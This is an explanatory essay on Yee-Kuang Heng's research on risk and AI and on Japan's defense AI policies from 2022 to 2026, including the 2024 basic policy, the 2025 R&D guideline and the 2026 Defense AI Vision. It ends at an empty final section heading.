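# Yee-Kuang Heng on artificial intelligence in Japan's security and defense policy

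## Heng's approach to risk and his writing on AI

Yee-Kuang Heng, a scholar of international security from Singapore, has been a professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy (GraSPP) since 2016. His faculty page, *Professor HENG, Yee Kuang*, lists his fields as strategic studies, defense cooperation between Britain and Japan, Japan's military exercises with European powers, and existential risks, meaning dangers that could end human civilization or set it back permanently. He earned his doctorate at the London School of Economics and taught in Dublin, St Andrews and Singapore before moving to Tokyo. His books include *War as Risk Management* (2006), *Risk, Global Governance and Security* (2009, with Ken McDonagh) and *Managing Global Risks in the Urban Age* (2016), a study of Singapore.

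He came to AI through this research on risk. *Heng Yee Kuang*, his entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of government research grants, lists him on two projects led by Hideaki Shiroyama, a colleague at the University of Tokyo. The first, in 2015–2016, applied a "risk approach" to security. The second, from 2018, was about the international governance of new information technology and biotechnology.

### Security as the management of risk

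People usually think of security as a contest with a known enemy. A government estimates the enemy's forces and intentions and tries to deter or beat it, and the war ends when one side gives up. A risk, by contrast, is a harm that may or may not come. It may be unintended, as with a pandemic, and even when a hostile state is behind it, nobody knows when or how that state will act. A government can only make the harm less likely or less damaging, and it has to keep doing so year after year.

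Success in managing a risk is harder to see than the defeat of an army, because nothing unusual happens, and officials struggle to prove that their spending made the difference. Governments may also need to act earlier, since waiting for proof of hostile intent may be too late when a danger comes without warning. The drawback of this approach is that no risk falls to zero, so there is no obvious point at which to stop, and officials can use a frightening enough story to justify almost any precaution.

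Heng states the idea more practically in the University of Tokyo's interview *International Security, Joint Military Exercises, and Scenario Planning*, which is undated but refers to Takaichi Sanae as prime minister. He says that once a worst case has exploited a country's vulnerabilities, the basic question of national security is "how effectively can we mitigate its impact and respond with speed?" That question is about the country's own weak points and how fast it recovers, and hardly about the enemy's plans.

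### Planning for breaks in the pattern

In the interview, Heng spends more time on scenario planning than on any other tool. It means constructing several plausible futures and rehearsing how to survive and operate in each. He is firm that this is not prediction. Statistical forecasting usually extends patterns found in past data, and it works while the future resembles the past. When a discontinuity breaks the old pattern, the data offer little guidance, and collecting more of the same does not help.

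His example is a sudden rise in geopolitical tension that halts exports of a critical commodity. He names neither the commodity nor the countries. In an economic model, the halt may count as an "exogenous shock", an event from outside the model's variables, but for the importing country it can be a matter of survival.

Suppose a country has imported a mineral without interruption for thirty years. A model fitted to those years may forecast import volumes accurately in most years, but it has no basis for describing a year without shipments. A scenario team starts by assuming that shipments have stopped. If stocks last 90 days and a replacement supplier needs 180 days to begin deliveries, the country faces a 90-day gap, however likely the halt was. The team can then ask which factories and hospitals get the remaining stock, who has the legal power to ration it, and whether another 90 days of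 stock would cost less than paying a second supplier now.

Deciding how much to spend on closing the gap requires at least a rough estimate of the event's likelihood, which a scenario does not supply. Heng considers unlikely events because they "would be catastrophic if realised". That is a good reason to examine them, but it doesn't help much in choosing among twenty such events.

Heng also describes two techniques that the British and Singaporean governments particularly emphasize. Horizon scanning is the search for early signs of emerging risks. The Delphi method combines expert judgments over repeated rounds. Typically, the experts answer the same questions separately, a coordinator sends them a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and everyone may revise their answers before the next round. Because the experts work separately, the most senior one cannot decide the outcome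 by speaking first, though the group can still agree on a wrong answer.

Singapore is his main case of a government that made such methods routine. He attributes this to the country's sense of vulnerability as a small island. From the 1980s it learned forecasting techniques from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell and tried them out in civil service training. In 1995 the Prime Minister's Office set up a Scenario Planning Office to write scenarios for the whole government, and in 2009 it added a dedicated think tank, the Centre for Strategic Futures. *Futures Ecosystems and Nudges for Futures Literacy* (Heng 2023), a working paper based largely on interviews, describes a quarterly meeting of deputy secretaries and a "Sandbox" meeting every two months where more junior officers swap ideas. By 2013, some 150 public officers were engaged in futures work.

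Heng also warns in the working paper, though not in the interview, that scenario planning tends to extrapolate from existing linear trends and is less suited to identifying sharp breaks such as the September 11 attacks, the 2003 SARS epidemic or the Arab Spring. He finds the same fault with forecasting. The two statements are compatible if the problem lies in how people write scenarios, since officials asked for three futures can easily describe the present, a slightly better version of it and a slightly worse one. The Centre for Strategic Futures had the job of investigating blind spots and experimenting with new methods, which suggests that Singapore's government had noticed the problem too.

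Heng describes Japan as being at an early stage. When the interviewer suggested that the country was lagging, he pointed to an agreement that GraSPP had signed the year before with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the OECD. He and his colleagues had also held informal discussions with ministry officials about Japan thirty years from now, particularly its shrinking rural communities. This work is all civilian, and in the working paper the only military activities he records are exchanges of people and methods. Researchers from the National Institute for Defense Studies, the Defense Ministry's research arm, have spent up to two weeks with the British defense ministry's in-house futures team, and the institute invited British specialists in policy gaming to a conference in 2022.

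Heng does not mention AI in the interview. His remarks there on scenarios, Japan and its allies are about security in general, so it would be unfair to quote them as his opinion of military AI.

### The comment and the talks, 2019 to 2022

Little of Heng's published work is about AI. As of August 2025, his entry in researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, listed 34 papers, 22 books and book chapters, and 19 talks. KAKEN lists 55 outputs, which overlap with these. Eight of the 55 have AI in the title, and all eight are conference talks. His only known written piece about AI is a comment from December 2020, "AI and the Technology Paradox: Learning from Japan's COVID-19 Response".

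Heng wrote a piece on AI and Japan's response to COVID at the invitation of the Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk in Singapore, where he had been an expert affiliate since 2019. The University of Tokyo announced it in a one-sentence notice, *Professor Yee-Kuang Heng was invited by the Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute* (2020), which gives the topic but not the argument. The piece's title indicates that he saw some paradox in the technology and some lesson in Japan's experience, but not what either was. Its topic is also an epidemic, which is only distantly related to the armed forces.

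He had been speaking about AI for at least a year by then. On 7 December 2019 he addressed a session on common security at the Tokyo Forum, which his university co-hosted. The University of Tokyo's session report, *Where is the world heading amid great-power rivalry* (2020), summarizes his remarks. He said that countries wanted global dominance in AI, citing Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in the field "will become the ruler of the world" and Donald Trump's 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI. But he argued that governments could still cooperate in many areas, including health care, and promote uses of AI in a way that kept its development from benefiting one side at the other's expense.

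Two leaders' declarations are weak evidence of a race, because they show ambition but little about what either country could build. Health care is also an easy case for cooperation, since a better diagnostic tool in one country does not threaten its neighbor. One side's gain is most plainly the other's loss in weapons and intelligence, and the session report includes nothing from Heng on either.

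Only the titles of the remaining talks are on record, so we know their topics but not what he concluded. Three pair AI with climate change. Two of these, from 2019 and 2020, concern national risk assessments, in which a government lists the dangers facing the country and compares them, usually by likelihood and impact. The third, from 2022, is about training governments in futures literacy, the skill of using imagined futures to question present assumptions. A speaker biography from the Centre for Climate Engagement similarly describes his work as "particularly on climate change and AI risks". Other talks covered managing AI's security risks (2019), AI and disinformation (2020), and how Britain and Singapore govern AI (2021). In a 2020 talk to the British International Studies Association, he asked whether the study of AI in international relations was a "standard trope or expanding intellectual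 horizons".

Heng's talk closest to the subject of Japan's defense was "Existential technological risks and geopolitical competition", though its title does not mention AI. He gave it in 2020 at a workshop on new technologies and the US–Japan alliance, run by the research institute Pacific Forum. All these talks predate the Defense Ministry's first basic policy on AI, of July 2024, and the AI Promotion Act of 2025, so they do not show his view of either.

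### AI in the 2023 working paper

Heng discusses AI most fully in his March 2023 working paper, where it is one example in an argument about how to get civil servants to think about existential risks at all. Early in the paper he recalls raising AI and existential risk with officials and getting the reply, "oh, something like those Terminator movies?" He wants to avoid policymakers' "allergic reaction" to the subject, a phrase he takes from an interview at a London consultancy.

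The film gives people an excuse not to listen, and it also misrepresents the risk as a single spectacular event. Heng draws attention to what Liu and colleagues called "boring apocalypses" in the journal *Futures* in 2018. These are slow-burning weaknesses in technological systems and the institutions that govern them, which leave humanity more exposed when a hazard arrives. Officials who expect a killer robot are unlikely to look for such weaknesses.

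Heng relied mainly on interviews. He spent September to December 2022 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and talked to British officials, consultants and people in Parliament. He also interviewed futures officials in Singapore. He takes his theory from the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who popularized the "nudge", a change in how choices are presented that shifts people's behavior without forbidding anything or much altering their financial incentives. Governments have long nudged citizens to pay taxes on time, and Heng asks how to nudge the officials themselves. Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges for rare, difficult decisions that give little prompt feedback, and Heng finds many of the same conditions among civil servants dealing with existential risks.

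Heng found that futures units try to make their work easy, sociable and fun. Britain's Government Office for Science publishes a toolkit and a "Trend Deck" of 118 long-term trends. Singapore's equivalent is a pack of cards on the forces that will shape the next twenty years, including a card on "human substitution" by technology and AI. Britain's defense laboratory explains AI and other subjects in "Biscuit Books", a series meant to be read over a cup of tea. An official in Singapore hoped that a common vocabulary would eventually produce a "shared house view" across government on topics such as climate change or AI.

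Heng makes two tentative suggestions about AI itself. The first is that setting out a complicated issue like AI properly may help officials see that more than one future is possible and that they have options. He also suggests role-play, citing 2020 work by Shahar Avin and colleagues on using it to explore AI futures. He thinks such exercises "may be a useful way forward" for getting policymakers used to the issues. A participant who plays a minister has to make a decision and then watch the other players respond, which is harder to dismiss than a briefing paper.

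It is much less clear whether any of this works. The interviews are good evidence of what futures units do and what their staff, who have every reason to believe in the work, think of it. They do not show that officials who played the game or attended the workshop later decided anything differently. Heng acknowledges this, quoting a consultant's admission that "futurists tend not to be very good to link futures work with outcomes". He also acknowledges that the effect of nudging is disputed, citing a 2022 reanalysis in which Maier and colleagues found no evidence for it after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. In one of his British examples, officials did not even use the government's own futures toolkit when they compiled the national risk report, because the report looked only two to five years ahead.

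The paper has very little on Japanese strategy. Heng quotes a passage from Japan's December 2022 National Security Strategy on global challenges that put "the very existence of humankind at risk". The examples in that passage are climate change and infectious disease, not AI. He does not discuss the Self-Defense Forces' use of AI.

Two collective works from the same year are related to the paper, though neither is a statement of Heng's own position. Heng and ten others co-wrote a Cambridge-led report, Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues (2023), *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance*, on how science should inform the governance of catastrophic and existential risks across regions and cultures. In *Global Governance of the New Information Technology and Biotechnology*, Shiroyama (2023) reported the results of the grant project that had supported Heng's research.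 The team compared how different countries and sectors govern AI and built a "risk chain model" as a practical framework. Among the project's conclusions, Shiroyama stressed futures literacy, soft law (rules without legal force) and mechanisms to ensure that organizations carry out the principles they adopt. Heng's paper is the project's contribution on futures literacy.

By 2024 Heng had added some reservations about calling AI an existential risk. He observed that futures units in Britain and Singapore may well identify AI as a serious threat, but that government documents do not usually call it existential. He thought the label can make a solution seem so far out of reach that policymakers give up. He also worried that the emphasis on AI could draw attention away from more likely threats, such as the next pandemic.

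## Japan's rules for defense AI, 2022 to 2025

Heng's reservations are about AI as a danger to civilization. Japan's Defense Ministry has had the narrower problem of bringing AI into the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), the country's armed forces, when many of the people who could build it have been unwilling to do military work. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, resolved in 1950 never to take part in research for war and renewed the pledge in 1967. Its members had seen the wartime government mobilize the universities, and much of the public shared their unease.

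The reluctance was still strong in 2015, when the ministry's procurement arm began offering research grants by open competition. The program drew 109 applications in its first year, 58 of them from universities and similar institutions. It caused a controversy in the press, and the total fell to 44 the next year. Companies stayed away too, and their applications fell from 29 to 10. The total recovered to 104 in 2017, and an AI project first won a grant in 2018. But even in 2023, when 12 of the 31 research themes on offer mentioned AI, none was directly about weapons. Pacifism is one reason for the reluctance, but Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, a defense scholar at Tokyo International University, notes that some people also expect defense work to come with stringent regulations (Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*). Clear rules could ease the worry about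 regulation but would hardly reduce pacifist objections.

Japan's national defense guidelines first mentioned AI in December 2018, and the three strategic documents of December 2022 went further. Heng has commented on only one of the three, the National Security Strategy, and only on its passage about threats to humankind. The National Defense Strategy describes new technologies as possible "game changers" and cites China's work on unmanned vehicles that use AI. The Defense Buildup Program contains more concrete plans, including software to collect and analyze public information, judge whether other countries' claims on social media are true, and forecast the security situation. It also includes plans to speed up command decisions with AI. The SDF still lacked a general policy on where AI was suitable and how to control it.

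### The 2024 basic policy

Japan's Ministry of Defense published its first basic policy on AI on 2 July 2024. Defense Minister Kihara gave two reasons: warfare was changing, with attacks through cyberspace and AI that helps commanders decide, and Japan's population was shrinking fast (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara*, 2024). Hinata-Yamaguchi adds that the SDF struggles to recruit not only because of demographics but also because many young people have no interest in joining.

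The Ministry of Defense's policy document, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), also compares Japan with other countries. The United States was studying AI for command systems that combine large amounts of data from different sources, and China wanted "intelligentized" forces. The ministry concludes that it faces a choice between becoming an efficient organization that shapes its own future and becoming an outdated one that falls behind.

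Officials chose seven fields for AI:

- detecting and identifying targets, for instance in radar tracks and satellite images
- collecting and analyzing intelligence
- command and control, where AI would draft courses of action for a commander
- logistics, such as forecasting which spare parts will run out
- unmanned vehicles
- cybersecurity, including attacks on the AI models themselves
- office work

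The list is not exclusive, and the ministry encourages staff to try AI elsewhere if it might solve a real problem.

The ministry also set out four conditions that make a task suitable for AI. People must already have identified the problem, and it must have a right answer or something that can serve as one. One of AI's functions, such as classification or anomaly detection, must fit the problem, and there must be enough good data to learn from. Finding a ship in a satellite image meets all four conditions. Drafting a course of action for a commander meets them much less well, because there is no large dataset of past battles labeled with the correct decisions.

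The policy partly allows for this. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, does not always need existing data, and the ministry suggests running simulations or even holding exercises to collect data. But a program trained in a simulation learns what works there, so someone still has to show that a real war would be similar.

The ministry acknowledges that AI is of limited use in situations without precedent because it learns from past data. Heng makes a similar point about statistical forecasting, though not about this policy. The ministry also says that AI becomes less accurate when data in the field differ from its training data. AI cannot take in everything going on around people and work out what the problem is, so they have to do that before using it. Under the ministry's policy, AI's role is to support human judgment, and people must stay involved.

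The ministry is just as direct about its own weaknesses. It had only begun building a data system for training AI in fiscal 2023, some of the work was still only planned, and the army, navy and air force used separate information systems. The policy therefore devotes many pages to common data formats, cloud storage and staff courses. It also calls universities dependable research partners, which was optimistic given the history. According to the Ministry of Defense's *ＡＩ導入推進* (2025), the program that pays for outside AI advisers and staff training had only about 118 million yen in fiscal 2025, less than a million US dollars.

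### The 2025 guideline

Japan had said abroad that it would not develop lethal weapons that operate entirely without human involvement, and it had endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military AI. The policy still left Japan's engineers without a procedure for putting those commitments into practice. The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) set out such a procedure, which Defense Minister Nakatani announced on 6 June 2025 (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025).

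It applies to every stage of research and development, starting with the first concept. It does not cover how units later use the equipment, and it seems not to cover finished systems that Japan buys abroad. Besides managing risk, the ministry wants companies to know in advance what it will ask of them, so that more of them take part.

Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive capability. If it does not, the system is low-risk, and the office running the project checks its own work against a technical list. Any other system goes to a legal and policy review before the project starts. The ministry cancels projects that fail this review. Systems that pass are classed as high-risk and go through a series of technical reviews.

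This simple test catches weapons but may miss other dangerous systems. A program that reads radar and radio traffic to warn a commander of an imminent attack would probably count as low-risk, because it neither has a destructive function nor directly feeds one. But a false warning could do more harm than a badly aimed missile, and Hinata-Yamaguchi warns that AI used in surveillance and command may not be able to tell intimidation, which is common around Japan, from a real attack.

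The legal and policy review has two requirements. First, it must be possible to use the weapon in compliance with domestic and international law, including the rules of war on telling military from civilian targets, avoiding excessive civilian harm and taking precautions before an attack. Second, the weapon must not be a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement, and it must allow "an appropriate level of human judgment" within a responsible chain of command. The ministry describes the second requirement as Japan's current policy, which it may revise as international discussions develop.

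A ministry meeting that includes legal experts and the responsible offices conducts this review. A separate meeting of the ministry's AI specialists handles the technical side and consults outside experts when necessary. It reviews the project at several points, including before work starts and before design approval, testing and operation.

### A target-recognition system under review

The Ministry of Defense could plausibly want an unmanned patrol boat that uses AI to recognize warships. *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), published by the ministry, includes a combat-support surface vessel, scheduled for 2024 to 2030, among its examples of AI projects.

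If the boat is unarmed and its AI only marks ships on a map at headquarters, the project is low-risk and the project office does its own assessment. If the boat carries a missile launcher and the AI's output goes to the system that aims it, the project needs a legal and policy review. If the boat is meant to fire by itself whenever it recognizes a warship, the review should end the project at the concept stage.

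The designers could instead have an operator approve every shot. They would still have to explain how the operator will judge the likely harm to civilians, because the operator could recognize a warship without knowing that a ferry is passing behind it. If the reviewers are satisfied, the boat moves on to the technical review, which has seven requirements. The questions below adapt those requirements to this imaginary boat.

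| Requirement | What reviewers might ask |
|---|---|
| Human responsibility | When does the operator step in, and what is the operator responsible for? |
| Operator's understanding | Do operators know when recognition tends to fail? What discourages them from approving every suggestion? |
| Fairness | Did the training images include enough fishing boats and ferries, or does the AI mistake some of them for warships? |
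| Verifiability and transparency | Can the ministry trace the data and algorithms that the contractor used? |
| Reliability and validity | How well does it work at night, in fog or against deliberate deception? |
| Safety | What happens to the launcher if the AI malfunctions? |
| Compliance with law | What prevents operators from using the boat in an unlawful way? |

An appendix suggests tools for answering such questions, most of them open-source, from a toolkit that the US Defense Department published. One measures the uncertainty of each prediction a model makes, and another detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

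The answers still require judgment. Suppose the boat's AI recognizes 95 percent of warships in tests and wrongly flags only 2 percent of other vessels. In a strait with 20 warships among 1,000 vessels, it would correctly flag 19 warships and wrongly flag about 20 civilian vessels, so about half the alerts would be wrong. The ministry requires testing with several measures, which should reveal this problem. But it sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewers have to decide what is acceptable.

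The guideline similarly leaves open what counts as human involvement. It sets no minimum time for an operator to check for mistakes, although an operator with ten minutes and a second camera has a real chance to catch one, and an operator with four seconds and a flashing button probably does not.

Much depends on the reviewers, who can stop a new weapon but work for the same ministry as the officials who want it. The Japan Times pointed out that having ministry officials do the screening makes objectivity a challenge, and that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much data companies disclose when it involves their intellectual property.

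 Outside experts could help, but the ministry consults them only when it sees a need.

### The civilian law and the first AI Basic Plan

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, within weeks of the guideline, and it came fully into effect that September. It mainly encourages the development and use of AI. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), as translated by Japanese Law Translation, requires the national government to draw up a basic plan, issue guidelines in line with international norms and study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. Universities and research institutes are to "endeavor" to develop AI and train people. Businesses are to endeavor to use AI and "must cooperate" with government measures.

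The Act has no penalties. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* describes the private-sector duties as nonbinding, but notes that existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright still apply, with their own penalties. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government can still give guidance to a business that neglects its obligations and may publish the company's name.

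The Act does not exempt defense. Article 3 describes AI as important for national security, and the defense minister, like every other cabinet minister, sits in the AI Strategic Headquarters. But the Act contains no rules about weapons, so in practice the ministry's own guideline matters far more to a defense engineer. The guideline is not a law, but the ministry can cancel a project such as the patrol boat. CSIS notes that Japan, unlike the European Union, imposes no special duty of human oversight on high-risk civilian AI. The patrol boat's contractor therefore has to show where the operator comes in, while a company building software to score loan applicants has no equivalent duty under the Act.

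Japan's cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, the country's first, on 23 December 2025. Its list of measures to promote AI use has one line on defense, which directs the Defense Ministry to use AI for "the fundamental reinforcement of defense capabilities". The plan also describes AI as a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and lists cyberattacks among the national security risks of AI.

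The plan has much more on domestic development. The cabinet wants Japan to do its own AI research, including basic research, and not rely solely on other countries. It also wants Japan to consider sovereignty and national security when developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications run. Kyodo News' *Japan to promote domestic AI development for national security* (2025), an article on the draft, cites government figures for fiscal 2024 on the share of people with experience of generative AI. It was about 27 percent in Japan, 81 percent in China and just under 69 percent in the United States.

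Those figures show that Japan was slow to use AI, but they don't measure its dependence on foreign models. Under the plan, government offices are to start using AI promptly. If the best available models are foreign, quick adoption may deepen the dependence that the cabinet wants to reduce. After about seven months, the government replaced the plan with the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

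### Two assessments of progress

Tomida Haruka, a Defense Ministry official writing in a personal capacity, sums up Japan's record as "cautious but steady progress" in RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025). She concedes that the 2024 policy may look late, since the United States, Britain and France had published theirs years earlier. But the ministry already had projects in all seven fields, including work on teaming crewed aircraft with drones and on decision support for unit commanders. She also approves of the attention to data and staff, both severely lacking. AI weapons in Ukraine and Gaza had prompted debate in parliament, and she thinks a public commitment to human involvement could calm unnecessary fears.

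Tomida wrote in February 2025, four months before the guideline came out. Her evidence mostly shows that projects exist, and she says little about how well they work. She also argues that holding back from AI is a strategic disadvantage when safety concerns are reasonably manageable. This is a fair argument as long as someone has checked that the concerns are manageable.

Hinata-Yamaguchi, with another year of evidence, is less impressed. He calls the progress "modest and incremental" because most of it has been in institutions and procedures, while the SDF is still testing what works. He expects problems with data centers, their electricity supply, and the security of the networks AI depends on. The SDF also needs computing specialists at a time when it struggles to recruit anyone. That weakens one of the main reasons for the policy, since AI can relieve a shortage of personnel only after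 the SDF has found the even scarcer people who can run it. He also blames a cautious bureaucracy that resists changing its structure and procedures.

The two accounts differ more over how much credit to give plans and procedures than over the facts. Hinata-Yamaguchi's is the more useful measure of the SDF's actual capability, because a military can have an excellent review process before any of its AI systems work. He also warns against a technology-centered approach, in which a military acquires AI before working out its operations, organization and training. He writes that AI should be "the enabler, not the driver" of defense readiness. The ministry gave its staff similar advice in 2024, telling them not to treat the use of AI as a goal in itself. Whether they follow that advice will depend partly on sharing data between three services that built their systems separately.

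## Allies, foreign suppliers and the Defense AI Vision of 2026

Sharing data with another country's forces is harder than sharing it among Japan's own three services, and it requires more than compatible computers. In his University of Tokyo interview, Heng divides interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to work together, into technical, procedural, legal and human kinds.

A Japanese and a British frigate hunting the same submarine must be able to exchange a sonar contact between their systems (technical), and both crews must know who reports it and who gives the next order (procedural). Each captain must also know when the other may legally fire, since their national rules may differ (legal). The human requirement is the hardest to write into a manual. If the British captain goes quiet on the radio for two minutes, the Japanese captain should have some idea whether that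 means hesitation or consent.

Heng thinks Japan's greatest barrier is of this last kind. English-speaking and NATO countries have held joint exercises for about 75 years, and their officers share what he calls tacit knowledge, habits of thought that people pick up by working together and would struggle to write down. Japan was not part of that history, and he says it can acquire this knowledge only through repeated exercises with partners such as the United States, Britain, Australia and India.

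Exercises are probably not the only way to learn how partners think, since officers also learn this by serving in each other's headquarters. A heavily scripted exercise may mostly teach them how the partner follows a script. But Heng also sees large exercises as a form of scenario planning, in which several countries find out together what would happen if somebody cut the undersea cables or blockaded a key port.

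European navies have taken part much more in the past two to three years. Heng attributes this to the war in Ukraine and to European fears that fighting in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea would wreck trade. When a British carrier group sailed to Japan in 2025, Norway sent one of its four frigates to escort it.

### Britain, Australia and the fighter program

Exercises can also serve a political purpose. Britain and Japan were training together on an unprecedented scale, although they had no formal alliance and were not trying to deter a common enemy. In *UK-Japan military exercises and mutual strategic reassurance* (2021), Heng explains that each country was reassuring the other, as Britain was anxious about its standing in the world after Brexit and Japan about its dangerous neighborhood. He tested this explanation by interviewing British and Japanese officials and analyzing how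 the two governments talked about each other. He found that warm diplomatic language, backed by the exercises, reassured both countries and greatly expanded the defense side of a relationship based mainly on trade.

Interviews suit this question because reassurance depends partly on how officials feel. But those officials had reasons to speak well of the policy, and an exercise could have reassured them without making the two navies any better at fighting together.

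Heng later co-wrote *Evaluating Japan's defense cooperation agreements* (2024), which examines the agreements behind such partnerships. The United States is Japan's only formal ally, but Japan has signed more and more defense cooperation agreements with other friendly countries, and researchers had no systematic way to tell what difference these made. The article proposes a matrix based on several performance indicators and applies it to Australia and Britain to evaluate how the agreements have transformed Japan's defense relations with each.

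Japan's most ambitious partnership is the Global Combat Air Programme, in which it is developing a fighter aircraft with Britain and Italy. The program's intergovernmental organization and industrial joint venture both have their headquarters in Britain, according to the UK Government (2025). In the interview, Heng calls the program a turning point for Japan's industrial base because the United States is not directly involved. The French research institute Ifri (2026) similarly describes Japan's defense exports as a way to preserve a sovereign defense industry and support the country's strategic autonomy.

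The joint fighter still leaves Japan dependent on other countries, but it shifts some of that dependence from the United States to Britain and Italy, which also need Japan. Heng seems comfortable with that. Given the uncertainty about future US administrations, he wants Japan to share scenarios and train with a wider range of partners. He was talking about security in general, but within months the Japanese government had a similar worry about AI.

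### Losing access to a foreign model

In June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to AI models in the class of Claude Mythos. The American company Anthropic had unveiled Mythos in April and at first restricted it to selected companies because it is so good at finding security flaws in software. National Cyber Director Yoichi Iida told Kyodo News that the suspension affected vulnerability scanning for key Japanese government systems, in an interview published in The Star as *Japan eyes using cutting-edge AI under preemptive cyber defence policy*. Iida concluded that Japan should not rely on any one model.

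Japan was also about to need such models more. In March the cabinet had decided that from 1 October the government could take "active cyber defence" measures, which counter a serious threat before the attack happens, for example by disabling a server that hackers were preparing to use. Iida considers it inevitable that Japan will use advanced AI in cyber defense, since attackers with similar models could exploit a newly found flaw in less than a hundredth of the time it used to take.

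He wants to automate more of this work while leaving the final decision to people, but he did not say how. The two aims are awkward to combine. If an attack takes minutes and an official needs an hour to approve the response, the delay cancels out most of the AI's speed. If the official approves every response immediately, Japan may disable a hospital server that the hackers had hijacked.

Government experts took up the wider problem in August, during discussions of national security policy. OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security*, a machine-written summary in its AI incident monitor, lists two dangers they raised. A foreign provider could suspend its service, or somebody could extract Japanese data through it. A month of questions from SDF analysts about one stretch of coast would reveal a good deal, even if nobody broke into a database. The experts urged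 the government to secure safe, continuous access to AI and to strengthen domestic development.

The government had also been revising its civilian AI Basic Plan. The draft second plan, released on 19 June, called for stronger defenses against AI-assisted cyberattacks, inspections of key government systems and a larger role for the Japan AI Safety Institute in evaluating advanced models, according to Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026). It also prioritized tools for detecting AI-generated disinformation.

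### The Defense AI Vision

The Defense Ministry published its Defense AI Vision on 27 November 2026, to build on the 2024 basic policy. The old policy required human involvement. The new one states that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", which Kyodo News described as stronger language in The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The five principles, as listed in 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026), are roughly these:

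1. Judgment and responsibility stay with people.
2. The ministry uses AI responsibly, under law and rules.
3. AI must be safe, reliable and transparent, and somebody must be able to account for it.
4. The ministry secures the ability to keep using the technology and data it needs, on its own terms.
5. Projects start from the mission, and the ministry introduces and improves AI quickly.

Under the first principle, the ministry wants people to move from merely checking what the AI produces to deciding in advance what it is for and how much authority it has, supervising it according to the risk, and stepping in when necessary. This suits AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks across several systems, because nobody could approve every step. But the Vision may therefore allow fewer checks on individual actions than the 2024 policy, even though it is firmer about who answers for a mistake.

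The ministry rules out letting AI make command decisions. AI is to sort information and narrow the options so that commanders can decide faster, and it should show as far as possible how certain a suggestion is and what it is based on. Staff will get training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The ministry also repeats that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement.

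The third principle fills a gap in the 2025 guideline, which covers only research and development. The ministry accepts that an AI system's performance may change after the system enters service. It therefore wants to keep monitoring the system, retest it regularly and after each update, and be able to return to the previous version.

The planned uses are close to those of 2024, with training and international missions added. The ministry will look for backup ways to keep unmanned vehicles and logistics running when AI or communications fail. It will also consider using AI on highly confidential information, with safeguards. More than before, it wants to connect these uses, so that a satellite image leads to a decision and then to a fuel delivery without anyone retyping the data at each stage.

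日本時事新聞 describes a practical approach to suppliers. The ministry wants to decide for itself when to update, stop or replace a product, even if a foreign company makes it. Before signing a contract, officials should check that they can keep the data and specifications when it ends. They should also avoid depending too heavily on one company. Autonomy does not mean making everything in Japan, and officials are to compare foreign and domestic products on performance, safety and continuity of supply. The ministry also wants to make AI for situational awareness and decision support more interoperable with the United States, while Japan keeps making its own decisions.

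The Vision has no budget or timetable, which the ministry leaves to a later implementation plan. The ministry's existing digital chief will also serve as chief AI officer and be responsible for data. The ministry promises to judge projects by what changes in the SDF's work instead of by the number of AI tools introduced. That promise will be easy to check once the plan sets targets.

### The strategic documents

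Japan had not adopted its revised strategic documents by 5 December 2026. The government was aiming for 18 December, and its expert panel was due to submit a report the week before, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Until then, drafts and briefings are the only sources on the documents' AI content.

The shrinking population is again a large part of the argument for AI in these briefings. Japan's Ministry of Defense told the expert panel in June, in *Transformation of Defense Capabilities* (2026), that a smaller SDF was unavoidable in the medium to long term. In October the ministry estimated that if recent patterns continue, the SDF will fall from about 220,000 uniformed personnel to about 130,000. This mechanical estimate leaves out the effect of better pay and conditions. The ministry's list of items for the revision included faster data processing with AI, AI to monitor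 social media for disinformation, and a better framework for command with US forces in Japan.

On 11 November the government briefed the ruling party on an outline of the revised security documents. They would cover "new ways of warfare" with AI and drones and make "denial", or convincing an enemy that an invasion would not be worth the losses, a key principle of defense (Jiji Press, *Japan to Feature Denial Capabilities in Security Documents* (2026)). *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, which opposes the revision, reported that the outline mentioned NGA Maven, an AI program that US forces use in command and control, and promised to promote "intelligentized warfare". The ministry had used the word "intelligentized" in 2024 to describe China's ambitions.

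An outline of the economic security sections followed two weeks later. Under these, Japan would aim to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China and reduce its reliance on other countries' AI (Jiji Press, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026)). It would also seek a technological advantage that made it indispensable to other countries. The ruling party thus heard about an American command system and about reducing reliance on foreign AI in separate briefings within one month.

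### Working with the United States without depending on it

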